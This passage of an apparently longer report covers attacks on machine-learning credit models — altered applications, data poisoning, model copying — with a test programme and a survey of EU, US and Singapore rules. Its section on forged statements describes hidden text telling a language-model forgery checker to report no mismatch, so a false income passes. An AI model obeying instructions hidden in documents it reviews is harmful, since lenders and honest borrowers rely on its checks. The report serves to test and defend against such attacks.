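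The defended model's 0.98 is suspiciously high, because a model under attack shouldn't do better than one that nobody has attacked. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts applications by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. The attack also seems to have shifted only future defaulters' applications, since the undefended model passed exactly 84.3% of good borrowers with or without it. If so, any sign of tampering identified a bad loan. Many real applicants who exaggerate go on to repay, so a lender shouldn't expect this gain.

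The training did little harm to performance on genuine applications, and training on a mix of all four attacks gave the most even protection. The overall pattern held when the team repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another American platform, but all the models were much less accurate on that data.

### Whether an applicant could make those changes

| Field in the experiment | How a real applicant could change it |
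|---|---|
| Income | By forging documents, if the lender doesn't check the source |
| Ratio of debt to income | Only by changing income or debts |
| Card balance and share of limit used | By paying cards down before the credit bureau's next update |
| Purpose of the loan | By choosing another option on the form |
| Postcode | By giving a false address, which identity and bureau checks may expose |

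The fields are mostly well chosen, but the changes to them are less realistic. A borrower who raises a stated income by 20% lowers the debt-to-income ratio by exactly a sixth, but the attacks changed the two numbers separately. An applicant can't type in a lower card balance, but could borrow from a friend to clear a card and run the balance up again after approval. The credit bureau's figure would then be correct when the lender saw it.

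The size of the changes is also a problem. Incomes in the raw data averaged $74,000 but reached $8.7 million, and a tenth of that range is $870,000. The researchers removed implausible values before scaling but don't report an upper limit for income. Even with a limit of $250,000, the attack could have added $25,000 to anyone's salary.

The experiment may understate the danger in one respect, because the attacks left Lending Club's own interest rate and risk grade unchanged. Both were inputs to the model, and a false income on a real application might have improved them too. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks don't fully reflect what is feasible or how lenders verify facts, so the fall to 0.87 is a stress-test result rather than a forecast of losses.

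The optimisation also suggests that getting facts from their source is a better defence than retraining, because each fact obtained this way leaves the set $A$. If income, debts and address all come from their sources, the applicant can alter only the loan's amount, length and purpose. The easiest way to get approved may then be to request a smaller loan, which does the lender no harm. Purpose is hard to verify, so a lender should be wary of a model that can turn a refusal into an approval when only the purpose changes.

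### A forged statement that carries instructions

In a second chain, an applicant changes the salary on a bank statement to £5,000 and adjusts the balances to match, to deceive the underwriter and pass the arithmetic checks. The applicant also adds invisible text with an instruction for a language model that looks for suspicious documents to report nothing unusual.

1. Document intake extracts both the visible figures and the hidden text.
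2. The balances add up, so the arithmetic check passes.
3. A language model compares the statement with the payslips. It would have noticed that the account numbers differ, but it follows the hidden text and reports no mismatch.
4. The credit model receives an income of £60,000 and approves the loan.
5. The false income later enters the table that trains the next credit model.

The chain depends on step 3. If ordinary software compares the account numbers, hidden text can't make it ignore a difference. Systems such as DocShield, which use a language model to reason about signs of forgery, are more exposed because the model reads the document it is judging. There is no well-known test of this combination, but hidden text in résumés and invoices has already changed language models' verdicts in experiments.

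Hidden text can also make a forgery easier to catch. Suppose a forgery detector catches 59% of altered statements, and comparing the text layer with the visible page catches 95% of files with hidden text. A forgery without hidden text gets through 41% of the time, but if the two checks fail independently, one with hidden text gets through only $0.41\times0.05$, or about 2%, of the time. A forger gains from adding hidden instructions only if the lender relies on a language model to find forgeries and doesn't check for hidden text.

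### A test programme

The limits in this table are illustrative starting points that a lender should adjust to its own losses and staff.

| Threat | What to attempt | What to measure | What should block release | What to log afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model inversion and copying | Query the model with a broker's access; run a membership attack on known records | How often the copy agrees with the model; members found at a 1% false alarm rate | A 95% accurate copy before any alert, or more than 2% of members found | Queries per account and runs of near-identical applications |
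| Data poisoning | Add 23 invented repaid loans to a copy of the training table | Whether the ledger check finds them, and how approvals shift by group | One invented loan passes the check | Every change to the table; approvals by group, compared with a frozen model |
| Altered applications | Search for the cheapest approval for applicants the model refused | Share who win approval by changing only unverified fields | More than 1% succeed | Incomes that bunch just above the level needed |
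| Prompt injection | Put harmless test instructions and false figures in sample documents | Wrong fields that reach the credit model | One success in 300 files | Mismatches between text and page; rejected outputs |
| Forged documents | Mix altered and genuine documents from volunteers | Forgeries caught and honest applications flagged | More flags than staff can review | The outcome of every flag |
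| Forgery with hidden text | Add instructions to forgeries that the detector already catches | Whether the detector still flags them | One flag disappears | Files that trigger either check |

A clean result in 300 files is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true success rate of an attack is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

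$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 attacks in a row fail, the lender can be 95% confident that their average success rate is below about 1%. But if those attacks consist of 12 files for each of Liu and Ming's 25 ways to make a PDF's text differ from what the page shows, any single method could still have a success rate of up to 22%, and an attacker will use whichever method works best. The lender should run further tests on the methods that came closest to succeeding.

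The test documents should include long files that combine several statements, since these can change how a service reads a PDF. They should also include invisible characters and look-alike letters from other alphabets, both of which Zeng and colleagues list as ways to get past text filters. The lender should run each file several times because a language model's answers vary.

Staff time limits how many false alarms a forged-document detector can raise. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year, of which 1% contain a forgery, and has 260 staff hours to review the ones the detector flags. If each review takes 20 minutes, staff can review 780 applications. A detector that catches 90 of the 100 forgeries can then wrongly flag at most 690 of the 9,900 honest applications, or about 7%.

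Loan requests that cluster at 4.5 times income in the logs are weak evidence of an attack, because honest borrowers often ask for the largest loan the rules allow. But employers don't set salaries to suit a lender's cutoff, so if far more applicants than usual report salaries just high enough to pass, someone may have learned the cutoff.

People who didn't build the system should run these tests, and they need the authority to delay a release. They should work on a separate copy of the system so that invented loans never reach the real training table. Logs also need limits, because a complete record of every payslip and query would be another store of private data to steal.

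The lender should repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the model, the software that extracts text or the types of document it accepts. It should also decide in advance how to respond to an alert. If the alert concerns the software that reads documents, for example, the lender could send files to staff until it finds the cause.

### Models and data from suppliers

A lender can test a supplier's model even if the supplier refuses to reveal the training data or code. It can keep a fixed set of genuine documents, forged documents and documents containing prompt injections, and run them through the service every week. A sudden change in the results may be the first sign that the supplier has replaced the model.

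The contract should let the lender run these attacks, and should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model and to report security incidents within a set time. The supplier should also say where it got its training data and which safeguards are on by default.

A lender that buys loan records can ask to match a random sample against bank payments. If 1% of the records are invented, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. This check would catch a careless or dishonest seller but could easily miss 23 invented couriers in a table of 50,000.

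### Where a small lender should spend first

Forged documents are the most pressing threat, so a lender with little money should work roughly in this order:

1. Make the cheap changes. These include hiding exact scores from anonymous users, taking tools away from the document reader, restricting its answers to typed fields, matching past loans to the payment ledger and keeping dated copies of the model and its data.
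2. Check income at its source. If each check costs £5, covering 5,000 applications costs £25,000. At £10,000 per undetected forgery, the checks pay for themselves once they prevent three.
3. Compare the important figures in the text layer with those on the page.
4. Buy a forgery detector, but only after a trial on the lender's own documents.
5. Hire outside testers, starting with the document reader.
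6. Consider differential privacy and specialised backdoor detectors last.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy too much on a small loan table, and the detectors do badly on tabular data. A lender should test for leaks much earlier in the order if it shares synthetic data, and for poisoning much earlier if it buys most of its training records.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. Article 15 requires such systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must cover data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model go wrong, and confidentiality attacks, which include model inversion. Applications altered to win approval count as designed inputs, and so does prompt injection, though the article does not name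 it.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for this class of system. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the class includes credit assessment. The date moved partly because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late. Lenders therefore know which attacks they have to address but not how much resistance will be enough.

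The Act will cover a credit model already in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly. Replacing a logistic regression with a tree-based model would probably count as a significant change, but retraining the same design on another year of loans might not. A lender could therefore put a weak model into service in November 2027 and stay outside the high-risk rules for years, though data protection law would still require it to keep borrowers' information secure.

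Most of the duties, including those in Article 15, fall on the provider, which is whoever develops the system or puts it into service under their own name. A lender that builds its own credit model is a provider, while one that buys a model is a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the instructions, assigning people to oversee the system and monitoring how it works. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the law also covers providers outside the EU if they sell there. According to the law firm Steptoe, providers must also keep a plan for monitoring systems after release, and the European Commission must give them guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

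It is less clear whether AI used for document intake is high-risk. The entry on creditworthiness excludes AI for detecting financial fraud, so a forgery detector probably isn't high-risk. A document reader that only extracts a salary might be exempt as a narrow procedural step, but one that judges applicants would be much harder to exclude. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to another law firm, Paul, Weiss.

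The Act also requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. These marks may help lenders spot forgeries, but a missing mark will be only weak evidence that a document is genuine. The 2026 amendments gave providers of systems on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to comply.

EU banks also have binding duties that don't depend on the AI Act. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires them to test important computer systems and manage the risks from technology suppliers.

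### Guidance in the United States and Singapore

American guidance on banks' models is advisory. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends checking a model before first use, monitoring it afterwards, comparing its predictions with what happened and having independent experts challenge it. These principles also apply to a supplier's model, even when the supplier keeps its code and data secret.

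The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It creates no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators also withdrew their 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

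The guidance covers ordinary credit models but excludes generative AI, including document readers built on language models. It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for those systems. It mostly addresses models that are wrong or misused, so a bank could follow it closely without ever testing for attacks. Binding duties come instead from laws, including those that require lenders to protect customers' information and give reasons for refusing a loan.

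The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued broader guidelines on 7 October 2026, covering all financial institutions and all kinds of AI (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). They set out what supervisors expect of each firm, in proportion to its risks, but are not legislation. An earlier draft gave prompt injection and data poisoning as examples of risks (Techgoondu, 2025).

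Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management, and until 7 October 2028 to meet those on staff capability and on controls throughout a system's life, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms remain accountable for AI from third parties, so a lender that buys its document reader is still responsible for it.

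| Rules | Legal force | Credit model | Document reader using a language model | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding | Covered if it scores individuals | Depends on what it does | 2 December 2027 |
| US model risk guidance | Advice | Covered, mainly at large banks | Excluded | 17 April 2026 |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | Supervisory expectations | Covered | Covered | 7 October 2027 and 2028 |

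Singapore's regulator plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether further guidance on AI agents is needed, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.
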